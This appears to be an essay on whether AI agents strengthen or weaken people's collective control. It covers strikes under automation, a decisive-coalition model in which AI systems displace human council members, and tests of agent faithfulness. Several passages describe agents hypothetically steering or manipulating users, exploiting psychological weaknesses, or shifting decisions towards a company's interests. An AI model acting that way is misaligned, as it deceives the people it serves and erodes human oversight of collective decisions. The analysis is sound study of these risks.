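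Suppose a thousand workers produce $1 million a day for their employer and want a raise of $100 a day each, or $100,000 in total. If they all strike, the employer loses $1 million a day and has a strong reason to settle. If AI can take over 95% of their work at little cost, the strike costs only $50,000 a day. That is less than the raise, so the employer can let the strike go on indefinitely. Agents that organised the workers flawlessly would not help, because the workers now have less power over their pay even when they all act together. The gap between what they could control together and what they do control might even shrink, but only because they could control less.

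The same reasoning applies to the use of force. Automated security forces would have no friends or relatives in the crowd, whereas some of the Belgrade police thought they did.

It is unclear how far governments would stop listening to people they did not need. Oil states are a rough comparison, because they can live on oil revenue instead of taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway has a great deal of oil and has remained democratic, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Even oil states need people to staff their armies and offices, which limits how far they can ignore the public, and AI could remove that limit.

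Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI could make it harder for people to coordinate by giving governments much more influence over culture and opinion. AI systems could also find and exploit people's psychological weaknesses faster than societies learn to resist. Personal agents could carry that influence, because people would rely on them for advice.

Unequal access to agents could widen the gap for some people while narrowing it for others. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out that people may differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run, though they think agents could reduce inequality if access were broad enough. Krier is hopeful because a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he suggests public vouchers for people who cannot afford an agent. But agents may not be like phones. Shahidi and colleagues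 note that if an agent performs better with more computing power, people may spend more on it when the stakes are higher. In a negotiation over a factory, the owner could then outspend each resident many times over. The residents could pool their money, but that is itself a collective action problem.

### Counting humans in coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux offer a way to track such losses. Their model uses *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a choice if they agree, whatever anyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. In a council of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition.

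They identify three routes by which AI could reduce human control. Humans may lose their place in decisions, AI systems may gain one, or AI systems may influence which options reach the people who decide. The first two change who sits on the council:

| Council | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions with only humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Three humans, after two lose their seats | 2 | 3 | 3 |
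| Three humans and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Two humans and three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 |

Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them. In the last row, humans can no longer pass anything without an AI system's vote, while the three AI systems can pass anything on their own. The model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A council that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, made up of every member, so an analyst has to check who belongs to the minimal coalitions as well as how many there are.

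AI control of the agenda is harder to count. If an AI system chooses which two proposals the five humans vote on, the council still looks like the first row of the table. The analyst would have to treat the choice of proposals as a separate decision in which the AI system is the only decisive member.

The model fits the strike well if the analyst looks at outcomes instead of formal votes. The workers were decisive over whether the factory ran until it was automated. But counting the humans in decisive coalitions does not measure how well they can coordinate. If a government cuts off voters' means of talking to one another before a referendum, the count stays the same, as joint capacity does, because every majority remains decisive. The size of the smallest decisive coalition is a partial guide, since three people can usually agree more easily than half a million, but it does not account for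 the possibility that some of them would rather leave the work to the rest.

AI agents make the count harder to interpret. A human official who approves whatever an AI system recommends still counts as a human in the coalition. An agent that votes exactly as its user wishes could count as an AI system gaining power, even if the user would not have voted without it.

### Whose control is it when an agent acts?

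Whether agents give the public more control depends largely on how faithfully they represent people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) explains that machine learning produces systems whose goals are hard to inspect. Even a well-meaning agent may misunderstand its user, or the user may be unable to say what she wants.

An imperfect agent can still be better than none. The AI model in Fulay and colleagues' study predicted people's positions from their interviews with 82% accuracy. If yes and no are equally likely, a vote cast with that accuracy gives 0.32 bits of information about a person's preference, compared with 1 bit if she votes herself. Delegating to the model would therefore lose about two-thirds of the information if she would otherwise have voted, but would still add some if she would have stayed at home.

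Mistakes matter much more when many agents make the same ones. Suppose agents vote for a million people on yes-or-no questions and wrongly turn 1% of the noes into yeses. When opinion is evenly divided, the agents will still vote correctly for about 199 users in 200. Yet if support typically varies by 5 percentage points around one half, these mistakes will change the result on about 4% of questions. The same number of independent mistakes, in both directions, would change it on only about one question in 2,000. Habermolt's near-identical opinions suggest that shared mistakes are a realistic danger. When agents agree because they run on the same model, the company that trained it has some of the control, much as a leader who coordinates a group can capture some of the group's power.

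Ownership also affects whose wishes an agent follows. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring to a platform from agents that the platform provides. The platform's own agent may work better on that platform, but it can steer people towards what suits the platform. Platforms can also restrict outside agents. Krier expects competition to solve this, because users can easily abandon a disloyal agent. That seems plausible for shopping, where people can compare prices, but less so for politics, where a user may never find out what a better agent would have achieved.

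Krier's proposal would also let companies decide which topics their agents refuse to discuss, and would bar all agents from helping their users break the law. Both rules are reasonable in most situations. But a company could use the first to stop its agents from organising a boycott against it, and a government that had outlawed strikes or protests could use the second to stop agents from helping to organise them. Agents might then be least useful to people who needed to coordinate against the powerful.

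A user may not be in control even if her agent is faithful and independent. People delegate to lawyers without losing control of their cases, because they can give new instructions or dismiss the lawyer. By the same standard, an agent's action counts as its user's own if the agent would act differently if her wishes changed, and if she has a realistic chance of noticing when it doesn't. Habermolt met the first condition to some extent, but its users rarely checked.

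Delegation may also affect what people want. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they debated directly and 13.9 when an agent debated for them. The difference is small, but these participants had just been interviewed and were paying attention. People whose agents debate while they sleep have far less opportunity to change their minds.

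### What would settle the question

Towns would be a good place to test agents, because they make many separate decisions that can be compared. Researchers could survey residents of many towns about what they want, offer agents to everyone in a randomly chosen half of them, and see whether decisions there move closer to the original answers. The survey would have to come first, because otherwise an agent that changed its users' minds would appear to have represented them faithfully. The optimistic view would gain support if residents of the towns with agents got more of what they originally wanted, especially if poorer residents benefited as much as richer ones. A shift in decisions towards the underlying model's biases would support the pessimistic view.

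A simpler way to check whether agents are faithful to their users is to have a random sample of users decide some questions themselves, without seeing their agents' choices, and then compare the two. Differences in the same direction would be a warning, though scattered ones would matter little in a large population. Researchers could also ask agents to help organise a lawful boycott of the company that runs them, and compare that help with what they give for boycotts of other companies.

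None of these tests would detect a loss of the power to withhold. Researchers could test for that by comparing strikes in occupations where AI has taken over different amounts of the work. If well-organised strikers win less as automation increases, Kulveit and colleagues are right about the mechanism, and better agents will not make up for the loss. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could return decisions to humans. A town council could switch its agents off for a month to see whether residents and officials still knew how to run things without them.
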